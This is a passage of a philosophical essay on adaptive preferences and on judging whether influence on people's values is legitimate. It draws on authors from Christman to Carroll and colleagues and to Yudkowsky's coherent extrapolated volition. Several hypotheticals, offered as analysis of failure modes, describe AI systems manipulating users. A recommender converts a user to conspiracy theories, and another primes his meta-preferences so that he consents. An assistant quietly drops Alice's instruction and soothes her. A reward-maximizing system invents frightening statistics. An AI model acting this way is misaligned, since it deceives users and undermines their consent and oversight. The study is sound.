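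Education fares better under the later version. A boy who fought every reading lesson arguably resisted the development of his love of books, which would count against that love on the 1991 account, but as an adult he can look back on the lessons without feeling alienated. However, the later version relies on the response of someone the influence has already changed. Suppose a sect isolates its recruits for several weeks and teaches them that newcomers reject the truth out of pride, which isolation cures. A recruit who later learns that isolation makes people suggestible can already fit this fact into the story of his life, and he may be grateful for it. The sect has shaped his response to the disclosure as well as his beliefs.

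Christman could reply that the sect's teaching distorts the recruit's reflection. That is probably true, but the boy's school also shaped how he reflects, so Christman would need a way to tell distortion from instruction. Quante objects instead that the 2009 version is too weak, because it seems to exclude only a deep alienation that leaves someone without even a minimally settled sense of herself. A woman could be quite uneasy about how she acquired a value and still pass. Quante also notes that the person need not actually reflect, since an onlooker can estimate what she would feel if she did. The result then depends partly on the onlooker's judgment.

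Colburn's test relies less on how the person feels. He thinks an influence is objectionable when it is covert, meaning that it explains someone's preference only as long as it remains hidden from them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema inserts single frames of ice-cream advertising into a film and the audience leaves wanting ice cream. They think they want it because it is nice. If they learn about the frames, they may find a reason of their own for wanting it, or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames can no longer be the whole explanation of a sincerely held preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if he knows he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

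This definition avoids the problem that Colburn found with hunger. People are usually unaware of what makes them hungry, but learning about it does not spoil their appetite, so the influence is unconscious without being covert. The definition also separates adaptation, which he says is always covert, from character planning, which never is. He adds a complication, suggested by a referee, in which someone who has failed to change her own character hires an expert in covert methods to do it for her. The methods would be hidden, but the decision to use them would be her own. Alice's case would look different if she had asked her assistant to make her stop worrying by any means that worked.

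A capable influencer can pass this test in at least two ways. The first is to work openly, such as by surrounding people with a single point of view until the alternatives seem strange. Colburn allows for this, since he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for a preference to be one's own and leaves open whether it is sufficient. The second is to plant a desire covertly, then disclose the method while giving people a reason to keep the desire. For example, the cinema could put up a notice about the hidden frames next to a sign advertising half-price ice cream. People who still want ice cream would then have a reason they know about, although most of them would never have looked at the sign without the frames. Colburn's test is therefore better at showing that an approval is suspect than that it is sound.

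Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, disputes even the negative half, arguing that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed covertly. A covert influence can indeed have a good result, as when a parent tricks a child into liking vegetables. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, goes further than before, holding that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. This seems hard to accept about ice cream, which presumably tastes just as good to people who saw the frames. But if the frames would have made them want it whether or not it was good, their wanting it is no evidence that it is good, as with Alice's contentment.

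Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, proposes judging whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how far the person directed it, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Legitimacy in this sense is a property of the process and does not depend on whether the new values are better. The central claim of her *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

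Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert but suspected he was missing something, so he listened carefully for several weeks until he began to enjoy it. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no view of jazz until a recommender system began serving videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, whatever one thinks of jazz. Finley's is ambiguous. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, the company had commercial reasons for its recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

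Being able to stop protects people only while they might want to stop. Finley could close the app at any time, and Alice could dismiss her assistant, but the influence may first remove their wish to do so. A clever influencer could therefore let people stop at any time and rely on nobody wanting to. Children are also a problem for Ammann's test, because they direct very little of their own upbringing. She presents the test as a starting point and suggests testing it further on parenting and education.

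Applied to the same examples, the tests often disagree.

| Preference | Christman (2009) | Colburn | Ammann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmgoers' desire for ice cream after the hidden frames | Depends on how they feel when they find out | Fails | Fails |
| A love of books that began in compulsory lessons | Passes | Passes | Doubtful, because the pupil could not leave |
| A recruit's faith in a sect that openly explains its methods | May pass | May pass | Depends on whether he was free to leave |
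| Alice's contentment with her diet | May pass, now that she no longer worries | Probably fails, if she took the soothing for honest reassurance | Doubtful, because she gave an instruction that the assistant dropped |

If the tests agree that something is wrong, as they may about the ice cream, that is a fair reason to discount the approval. Passing them is weaker evidence in the approval's favor, particularly when someone skilled and patient has had time to prepare for them. None of the three tests can rely entirely on asking the person after disclosure, because false impressions can survive it, as they have in experiments where researchers misled people and then debriefed them.

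### Pressure, attention and injustice

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew imagines that you offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf because you always want other people to have what they want. Your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself, so you developed selfless preferences, which you sincerely endorse. In another case, you consent to dangerous surgery because everything around you, from films to school lessons, has taught you that a life without work is worthless. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take the ornament or for the surgeon to operate, even though nobody has threatened you in either case and people can hold preferences like these for admirable reasons.

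Enoch (2020) holds in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that preferences are not autonomous when injustice has shaped them in the appropriate way. But Pettigrew describes a third person, Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of pressure from an unjust society and a demanding partner. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Games that had seemed dull become a way of forming a bond, and Holt now values being a parent. If Holt agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have come to want a second child without the injustice.

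He argues that Holt's preference differs because it came from paying attention to the thing itself. Pressure put Holt in contact with a child but left Holt to decide what to make of the experience. Threats leave people less free to make up their own minds, and one-sided information leaves them free to do so but without the ideas they need. Enoch could perhaps accommodate Holt's case, because he says only that injustice must shape the preference in the *appropriate* way. Even then, the appropriate way would still need to be explained.

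Pettigrew's account gives a better reason than the earlier tests for trusting a grateful pupil, which is that the pupil has read the books. But other people can direct what someone attends to. The sect can give a recruit months of close contact with its communal meals and singing, and none with former members, so that he attends only to a selected part of it. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to know what the recruit ought to have seen, which requires some view of what the sect is really like.

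### Judging by flourishing instead

Some philosophers stop looking for the right kind of approval and judge people's situations by an account of human flourishing, meaning what a person needs to live well. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), lists ten central capabilities she thinks every society should secure, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and health visits.

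This example is a problem for a purely historical test, because the women's complaints have a suspicious history too. The programme set out to change their attitudes, and it succeeded. Nussbaum can say that the new attitudes are better simply because the women were malnourished, however they felt about it. Her list leaves people some choice, because it covers what they should be able to do. Someone with enough food may still decide to fast.

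Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), defines troubling adaptive preferences as ones that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that developed under conditions unfavourable to it, and that would probably change under better conditions. She denies that such preferences are any less the person's own. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband and sons may be making a careful decision in a household where her security depends on them. Khader wants development workers to discuss the situation with such women before trying to change it, because outsiders often misunderstand their options.

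This approach avoids the original circularity, because making Alice content with her diet doesn't make it healthy. But someone has to write the account of flourishing, and the writers' views were shaped by an upbringing too. Nussbaum hopes that people with different religions and philosophies will be able to agree on her list, and if its authority depends on that agreement, the approach relies on approval again. It also gives up part of the appeal of endorsement tests, which was that nobody had to decide for Alice how she should live.

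### When adaptation is reasonable

Bruckner has also defended adaptive preferences in general. Everyone's options are limited, and most people come to like what they can have. A woman who wanted to live by the sea but found work inland may grow fond of the hills. It would be strange to tell her that she has no reason to buy a house in the hills because she would have preferred the coast if it had been possible. Bruckner thinks that people have reason to act on an adaptive preference if they would endorse it on reflection. He acknowledges that this test is incomplete. People can endorse irrational preferences on reflection, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

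This would again be circular as a general test of influence, because a person's circumstances can also shape her reflection. But Bruckner and Elster are partly answering different questions. Bruckner asks what a person has reason to do, given her preferences, while Elster's example concerns whether those preferences can justify the arrangement that produced them. The fox may be wise to forget the grapes and look for other food, but if someone had fenced off the vine, the fox's lack of complaint would not justify the fence. Similarly, Alice's contentment may give her a reason to keep her diet, but the assistant's developers cannot use it to show that the assistant treated her well.

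Disability shows how outsiders can go wrong by discounting an approval too readily. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not want to be without their disability. Others often explain this away as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes replies that this explanation is circular. A preference is adaptive in the objectionable sense only if the person has settled for something worse, so a critic who calls disabled people's satisfaction adaptive has already decided that being disabled is worse, which is the question their testimony was supposed to help answer. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she adds that dismissing this testimony can be a form of injustice, because prejudice against a group then keeps people from believing its members about their own lives.

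Accounts of flourishing do not automatically avoid the problem. If an account lists normal hearing as part of living well, then a happy deaf adult is by definition missing something, whatever he says. Harman's view that parents should choose a cochlear implant for a deaf baby is open to this challenge. She can reply that she is not relying on suspicion about how deaf adults came to be happy, but she still needs reasons to think that hearing makes a life go better, and deaf people's testimony bears on those reasons.

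Barnes argues that a critic needs independent grounds for thinking that disabled people are badly off before using adaptation to explain their contentment. Her argument allows that disabled people may adapt, and that adaptation may hide a loss. Sen had grounds for thinking that widows in Bengal were badly off before he looked at how they described their health, and adaptation then explained why they did not complain. For disabled people, such grounds could include pain that a person has stopped mentioning, or a service that she no longer asks for because nobody ever provided it. Without them, the critic could use the same argument against anyone whose contentment he finds surprising, and every further report of contentment would seem to confirm that the person had adapted.

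## Judging by the person as they were before the influence

An evaluator can avoid some of these disputes about how an approval arose by asking for it before the influence begins. Under the pre-influence standard, an influence is acceptable if it is good by the values the person held beforehand. The main argument for this standard is that an influence that hasn't started cannot have shaped the values used to judge it. Before his first exposure to conspiracy theories, Bob rejects the idea of being converted to them, and even a system that is very good at converting people can't change that earlier judgment. Asking him beforehand also gives the evaluator a chance to prevent the conversion, whereas Bob's approval as a convert comes only after it has happened.

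Bob's parents, his teachers and a good deal of advertising helped to form his earlier values, but the system he is judging did not, provided that the evaluator has picked a date before its influence on him began.

There are three ways to apply the standard, and they can give different answers. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A recipe app might bring this about by suggesting a few mushrooms every week. If its designers use the person's existing tastes as a fixed measure, the app should leave mushrooms out, because every dish with them scores badly. If the designers require consent in advance, the app should explain the plan and wait for an answer. If they go by meta-preferences,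 the app can probably go ahead, because the person already wants to acquire the taste.

### Using the starting values as a fixed measure

In the model of Carroll and colleagues, the subscript on the reward function marks the judge. A fixed measure uses $\theta_0$ throughout, so the person as they were at the start scores every step. They call this the initial-reward objective. Developers may end up with something close to it if they first train a model of what a person wants and then train an AI system to score well according to that model. Carroll and colleagues show that a system trained on this objective can still have an incentive to change someone's values, even though it gets no credit for the change, and that the objective can cause other harm as well.

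Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers find out what he wants. He scores every exposure at +100, so ten steps of constant exposure earn the system 1,000 points, and ten steps of inaction earn it nothing. Left alone, he would have returned to his original values after a single step, but the system keeps him a convert for as long as it runs. If he recovered by chance, the best policy would be to convert him again, over his sincere objections, because only the values he held at the start count. This is lock-in, which means fixing a person's present values in place and blocking or ignoring later, legitimate changes.

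The developers could ask Bob again every few months and retrain the system on his answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that this might not help, since Bob may ask for more conspiracy theories after spending those months reading them. His new answer comes before the next round of exposure but after the last one, so the system being judged has partly shaped it.

A defender could reply that the developers should have used Bob's values from before he became a conspiracy theorist. That would fix the example, but the developers would need to know that his values had changed and what they were before. They would also need a reason to prefer the earlier values. If Bob had grown up among conspiracy theorists and left them at thirty, few people would want a system to serve the values he held at twenty.

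The objective can also prevent growth in someone nobody has manipulated. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that developers train on the current preferences of its user, Charlie, using long simulated conversations. Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The objective can likewise hold back the child who resists learning to read.

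Charlie's case is less clear if he came to the chatbot because he wanted to change. His starting values would then include a wish to have his thinking challenged, and a system that flattered him would go against that wish. But the initial-reward objective can reflect this wish only indirectly, through the scores he gives to particular conversations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a reward function might capture such wishes better if it could score the change from one set of values to another, but their own model doesn't include this.

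Carroll and colleagues' remaining case is the most surprising, because a system changes someone's values in the course of serving those values. They adapted it from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and its subject is also called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. His starting values imply that the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. As a poet, he would score this life at −10 per step, so his total would be −1,000 after a hundred steps and would keep falling. Carroll and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases in which the later person is arbitrarily unhappy.

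The assistant would not obviously be wrong to help, because Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people often make sacrifices for an ambition. But someone who suffers for her art usually still cares about it. The later Derek has lost both the ambition and the happiness, and Carroll and colleagues think it is undesirable to keep him miserable for a goal he no longer has.

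Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and she too may come to object to that instruction. Most people would probably want her assistant to hold out for a while, but would want Derek's assistant to let him give up poetry. The difference seems to be that Alice gave the instruction because she expected to be tempted, while Derek did not expect to stop caring about poetry. A system that has only their starting scores would have to treat them alike.

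### Judging by the person who would have existed anyway

People's values also change without any help from AI, and a fixed measure ignores this. To repair it, a designer could judge each step by the values the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This course of development is the inaction baseline. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective natural shifts reward:

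$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing, and $P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state $\theta$ at step $t$ under that policy. The formula averages the scores given by the person's possible selves at step $t$, weighted by probability. The system can't gain their approval by influencing them, because nothing it does affects the probabilities. Unlike the starting person, these selves can grow. If Charlie would have begun to question his habits of thought after a month, the chatbot loses points for encouraging those habits from then on.

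Applying this to Bob, when he starts as a convert, gives the following totals over ten steps.

| Policy | Judged by Bob's starting values | Judged by the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expose him at every step | 1,000 | −800 |
| Expose him once, then stop | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Constant exposure now does badly, because after the first step the baseline Bob has returned to his original values and scores each exposure at −100. The best policy still exposes Bob once, because he starts out as a convert, but not after that.

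The repair does not help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept dreaming about poetry, so every version of him on the baseline wants him to be a poet, and the test does not count the unhappy poet's view. A similar problem arises in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, where users enjoy clickbait at first, then become disillusioned with everything the recommender offers. A user whom the system had left alone would never have seen the misleading headlines or become disillusioned, so by that user's values the next piece of clickbait always looks appealing. The main argument for listening to the later person was that they had learned from the experience, but the baseline user, being free of the system's influence, has learned nothing from it.

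Doing nothing doesn't always leave people with good values, either. Left alone, Charlie might become more and more convinced that he is worthless, and the chatbot would then have to satisfy the preferences he held while believing this. Carroll and colleagues say that a designer who uses this objective gives up on improving people's values beyond what would have happened naturally. A stricter objective forbids the system from changing the course of a person's values at all, but in most of their examples the best policy under it is to do nothing.

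It is also difficult to say what "doing nothing" would mean. For a therapy chatbot, it could mean that Charlie sees a human therapist, confides in a friend, or talks to nobody. For a video site, it could mean an empty page, a list of the newest videos, or another company's recommendations. Ashton and Franklin discuss an earlier proposal, by Carroll and other colleagues, to penalize recommender systems for shifting users' preferences unnaturally. The proposal counted a shift as natural if a user would undergo it after seeing a random selection of items. Researchers can estimate such shifts, but hardly anyone would watch videos at random if the recommender did not exist. In later work, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and conclude that the harder it is to define inaction in a setting, the more cautious developers should be about influence there.

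### Asking which changes a person would welcome

Ashton and Franklin have a further objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the baseline. A baseline can show that a system changed someone's preferences. Another technique they discuss goes further and stops an algorithm from using such changes to achieve its goals. But neither shows whether the person minds the change. Suppose a video site gets one user interested in cooking and another in celebrity gossip. The first is delighted with her new hobby, while the second enjoys the gossip but wishes he didn't. The site caused both changes, perhaps in the same way, so an analysis of causes would treat them alike. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," Ashton and Franklin conclude, and they think the system has to learn what users want their preferences to be.

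They separate several things a user might want. Someone can dislike one of his own preferences, as with a guilty pleasure, without wanting to lose it. He can also have views about what he should like in future, as in the mushroom example, and about which methods may change him. A smoker might be glad to lose the craving through a support group but refuse hypnosis. A system that recorded only "wishes he liked gossip less" could easily get the other two wrong.

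One clear advantage of judging by a person's meta-preferences is that, according to Ashton and Franklin, they are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but changing her wish to be healthy might take something like a chronic illness. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and two other researchers add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who loves football and faintly wishes he preferred opera may not welcome a system acting on that wish.

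Ashton and Franklin propose preference-change consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could tell the user and ask permission before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's contents before they watch. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, the user could say this was wrong, and the system would treat the viewing behind that inference as an anomaly.

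The proposal requires much more than film classification does. As Ashton and Franklin say, a classification doesn't predict how a film will affect anyone. A censor can count the violent scenes, but a recommender would have to forecast that a particular video, together with the hundred that might follow it, will make a particular man more suspicious of his neighbours. Even an accurate forecast might not mean much to him beforehand, if becoming suspicious is one of the experiences that L. A. Paul says people can't understand until they have them. The wording of the request may also affect his answer, as it did when Thomas's doctor described the operation.

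Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a more basic problem. A recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences, and then change their preferences with full permission. For example, it could spend several months showing Bob videos about how brave and open-minded it is to question official accounts. Bob might begin to wish he were more like that. The system would then ask if he wanted to see some conspiracy theories, and he would agree. His consent would come before the exposure, as the rule requires, but only because the system had prepared him for the question. Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easy this would be.

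Requiring Bob's consent to the first set of videos as well may not be enough, because the system could have prepared him for that request too. Advance consent protects Bob only if he answered at least one request while the system had no influence on him, so it also depends on finding a date before the influence began.

### A patient whose competence depended on a device

Doctors in the Netherlands once faced such a choice about a patient whose state of mind they could switch by adjusting his deep brain stimulation. In this treatment, electrodes implanted in the brain deliver electrical pulses that relieve symptoms such as the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes the case. Three years after the 62-year-old man began treatment, a hospital admitted him with mania that the stimulation had caused and that a mood stabilizer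 did not relieve. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, had run up serious debts, and was no longer mentally competent to make his own decisions. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting controlled those symptoms without impairing his mind.

He could therefore live in a nursing home, bedridden and clear-headed, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage daily tasks. After a long ethical discussion, the doctors decided that he was competent to make the choice while unstimulated. In that state, he chose the stimulation and the ward, and he was then legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

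Once an influence has changed someone, usually nobody can consult the person as they were before, but these doctors could bring back something like the patient's earlier self. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, calls a change reversible in a "full-blooded" sense if people can control when it ends, unlike a cold, which goes away in its own time. Pugh thinks this control gives patients more freedom, because they can reconsider stimulation as it continues, while an operation that destroys brain tissue is final. In the Dutch case, however, the patient could not competently reconsider while he was manic. Being able to reverse the change would protect him only if someone else turned the stimulation down from time to time and asked him again.

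The doctors picked the unstimulated man because he was competent, and his resemblance to the patient before surgery was not enough by itself. The doctors themselves judged his competence, so the choice of judge relied on the opinion of people outside the influence. The doctors also assumed that the competent man could decide for the manic one, who would live on the ward. Like the young Derek, he was choosing a life for someone with a different mind. According to Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, the philosopher Walter Glannon finds this paradoxical because the patient made an autonomous decision to give up his capacity to make later ones.

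It is also unclear how closely the man, with stimulation off, resembled the person he was before treatment. After three years with the device, he presumably remembered something of what stimulation was like, so it could have affected his verdict even while it was off. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer, whom Richter quotes, suggests that he may have felt authentic when stimulated and found life without stimulation alienating. Richter replies that this is speculation, since nobody has published the patient's own account. Stimulation may also have changed his brain. Pugh cites research suggesting that more than four and a half years of stimulation may reorganize the brain in ways that persist after it stops, though a study of patients after six months found no such lasting effect, and this patient's three years fall between the two.

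Richter also asks what should happen if a device left a patient competent but changed his personality. Suppose he had signed a statement before surgery asking doctors to remove the device if this happened, and he now treats everyone badly, feels entirely himself, and wants to keep it. Richter thinks that removing it would intrude too far on his autonomy, whatever he had signed, but accepts that such a statement could help in a case of mania that doctors cannot treat. On this view, the earlier person's wishes count only when the later one is unable to decide.

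Leentjens returned to the case with two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They argue that a change in someone's values and self-understanding is not wrong in itself, since a divorce or the death of a partner can cause one too. They think the change should be judged by whether patients experience it as disruptive or liberating. The question is humane, but it makes the changed person the judge again, so a device that altered people's values and also made them feel liberated would pass this test.

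### Finding a "before" after years of use

Nobody can switch off the influence of ten years of conversations with an AI assistant the way doctors can turn down a stimulator. When the influence has been continuous, an evaluator who wants to consult the earlier person has to choose a date, and that choice can determine the result.

The safest date for independence is the day before someone first used the system. But the person's values from that day may now be badly out of date. A woman who began using an assistant at twenty may have children at thirty-five, and her younger self had no opinion about how to raise them. Using her values at twenty as a fixed measure would repeat Charlie's problem over a much longer period. A child who has used AI since learning to talk has no earlier adult values to go back to. Even for an adult, the day before first use may be too late if her friends, newspaper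 and employer were already using similar systems.

Using a more recent version of the person as the judge keeps the judge's views current, but more of the influence will have shaped them. Suppose that an assistant moves a man's political opinions by 4 points a year on a scale of 100. He would accept a change of up to 5 points in a year, but a shift of 50 would appal him. Every January, an evaluator describes the coming year's change and asks for his consent, and he gives it. After thirteen years he has moved 52 points. The evaluator asked him honestly and in advance each time, but nobody ever asked him about the total change. It would help to ask him in the first January about all thirteen years together, though he might then also reject opinions that he would later have reached for good reasons of his own.

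If the evaluator moves the date forward at every step, "before" means "now". Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective myopic, because the system looks only one step ahead and scores that step by the person's present values. It does well with Bob if he starts with his original values, because the system would lose 100 points for his first exposure and get no credit for the approval that would follow. But it would keep exposing Bob if he were already converted, and it would also choose clickbait every time.

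Developers could at least record what users want at several dates, so that they don't have to depend on anyone's memory. But a record may not cover cases the user hadn't considered. When Alice gave her instruction, she may not have been thinking of a slice of cake at her daughter's wedding. Nobody can now ask the earlier Alice about it, and the present Alice has spent years with an assistant that soothes her. Someone would have to work out what the earlier Alice would have said if she had thought about it more carefully.

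## Judging by an idealized self, and how reflection can be steered

Under the idealized standard, an evaluator judges an influence by what the person would approve of under better conditions, such as full information, sound reasoning and plenty of time. For Alice, that means what she would approve of if she knew what her diet was doing to her, knew why the assistant had changed its manner, and had thought the matter through. This replaces her judgment at the time she gave the instruction and her judgment after the assistant soothed her worries.

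People already reason this way about ordinary mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple but has no wish to try it. The informed person seems the better guide in all three cases, as in the case of the homeowner with damp behind her plaster.

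The idealized standard might also distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores were identical. With full information, Bob would probably stop believing in conspiracy theories, while Diana would probably still like exercise. The evaluator also does not seem to impose anything, because the values still come from the person.

That last claim is most likely to hold for someone like Fred, who has one clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. Alice wants both comfort and health, and no fact about her diet determines how much of one is worth giving up for the other. If her idealized self has decided this, something besides information led to the decision.

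### What each version idealizes

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Loeb (1995) describes this process as, roughly, the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and some desires fade. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after this process.

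Peter Railton's 1986 version is more demanding. A person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and made no errors of reasoning. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only established facts, and that Railton's version, unlike Brandt's, appeals to meta-preferences. In Railton's example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would be hard for him to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. The informed self advises the actual self rather than simply choosing for itself, which matters because their needs differ. A woman who knew everything would not need a French course, but she could still want her actual self to take one.

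Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her principles and particular judgments until they fit together. She does not need to know everything to reach it. She starts from judgments she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and she may later reconsider what she kept. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

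Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI far more capable than people should take its initial goal from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers the case of Fred's boxes. Thinking faster includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would find a simple method after another week's thought.

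The clause about the people we wish we were goes beyond correcting errors of fact. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would look back on the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together means that the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another, since nobody would develop normally alone. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes agree, and people's wishes about how they are extrapolated would also count. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky links the proposal to Rawls's idea by writing of combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species.

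| Version | What it improves | What counts as the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Exposure to established facts, repeated and vivid | The desires that remain |
| Railton | Knowledge and reasoning, without limit | What the informed self wants the actual self to want |
| Rawls | The fit between principles and judgments | The views that remain once they fit |
| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, thinking, character and shared growth | Wishes on which the extrapolated people agree |

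In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, all of these can supply a privileged-reward objective, which puts one fixed cognitive state, $\theta^*$, in the subscript of the reward function. The designer treats $\theta^*$ as the correct judge and uses it to score every step, whatever state the actual person is in. Their examples include coherent extrapolated volition and methods that correct for people's cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective if the designer picks a judge whose scores lead to good behaviour, but the designer can't use the notation to choose that judge.

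A good judge also does not guarantee that the actual person will come to resemble it. Suppose that informed Alice gives 10 points for each day the actual Alice eats healthily. Over sixty days, the assistant could spend thirty days teaching Alice about nutrition, then earn 300 points as she eats well for the other thirty. Or it could frighten her with invented statistics on the first day and earn 590 points over the remaining fifty-nine. Unless informed Alice also penalizes lying, the second policy scores higher, and it leaves the actual Alice less well informed than when she started.

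### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Velleman objects to Brandt that a person can learn the same facts in different forms, and that the form affects the response. The professor could learn about the weather in Los Angeles from a table of monthly temperatures or from a film of people swimming in January. If the film makes him want the job and the table does not, there is no single answer to what he would want given the facts. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid does not solve this problem, because a film of the morning traffic would also be vivid and could put him off the job.

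A defender could have the professor see the facts in every form, which might work when there are only two. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were the same. Someone who sees both descriptions together may notice that they are equivalent. But someone could make endless films about Los Angeles, and the professor would have to watch them in some order and proportion. How he is asked for his verdict matters too, since *Constructive Alignment* also reports that people express different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

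*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that Brandt's procedure is closer to conditioning than to reasoning. Picturing something repeatedly until a desire fades may produce healthier desires, but that does not show that the old ones were irrational. Brandt replied to his critics that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually weaken it. The book responds that what would happen is still hypothetical, so this does not bring the test any closer to reality. Advertisers also use repetition and vivid images, which is worrying for an endorsement test because a desire that fades under them may have been mistaken or may simply have been worn down.

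One person may be unable to learn everything a fully informed judge would need to know. L. A. Paul's argument that people must live through certain experiences to understand them implies that such a judge would have to have lived many lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that some of these lives exclude each other. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish is not knowing what other ways of life are available, and a judge who has lived in a city cannot experience that. The judge could live the lives one at a time and forget each before starting the next, but would have to recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that someone would be a reliable judge after that. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that people appreciate a life through their own temperament and concerns. Someone changed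 enough to appreciate every life might no longer have a point of view that the original person had reason to trust.

One reply is to require the idealized judge to know only what is relevant to the choice. Alice can compare two diets without having been Amish. This more realistic standard probably works for most everyday cases, but it does not help someone deciding whether to have a child, who still has to compare a life she knows with one she can't imagine. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant to Alice, and her assistant's developers may prefer to leave out how they trained it.

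*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, could die out completely. Educating the hunter-gatherer until he became the computer scientist would change his interests as well as his knowledge. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about Fred, whom he later imagines as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI. This Fred would need years of schooling before he could say what AI he would want, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the men he might become.

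### Choosing among the idealized selves

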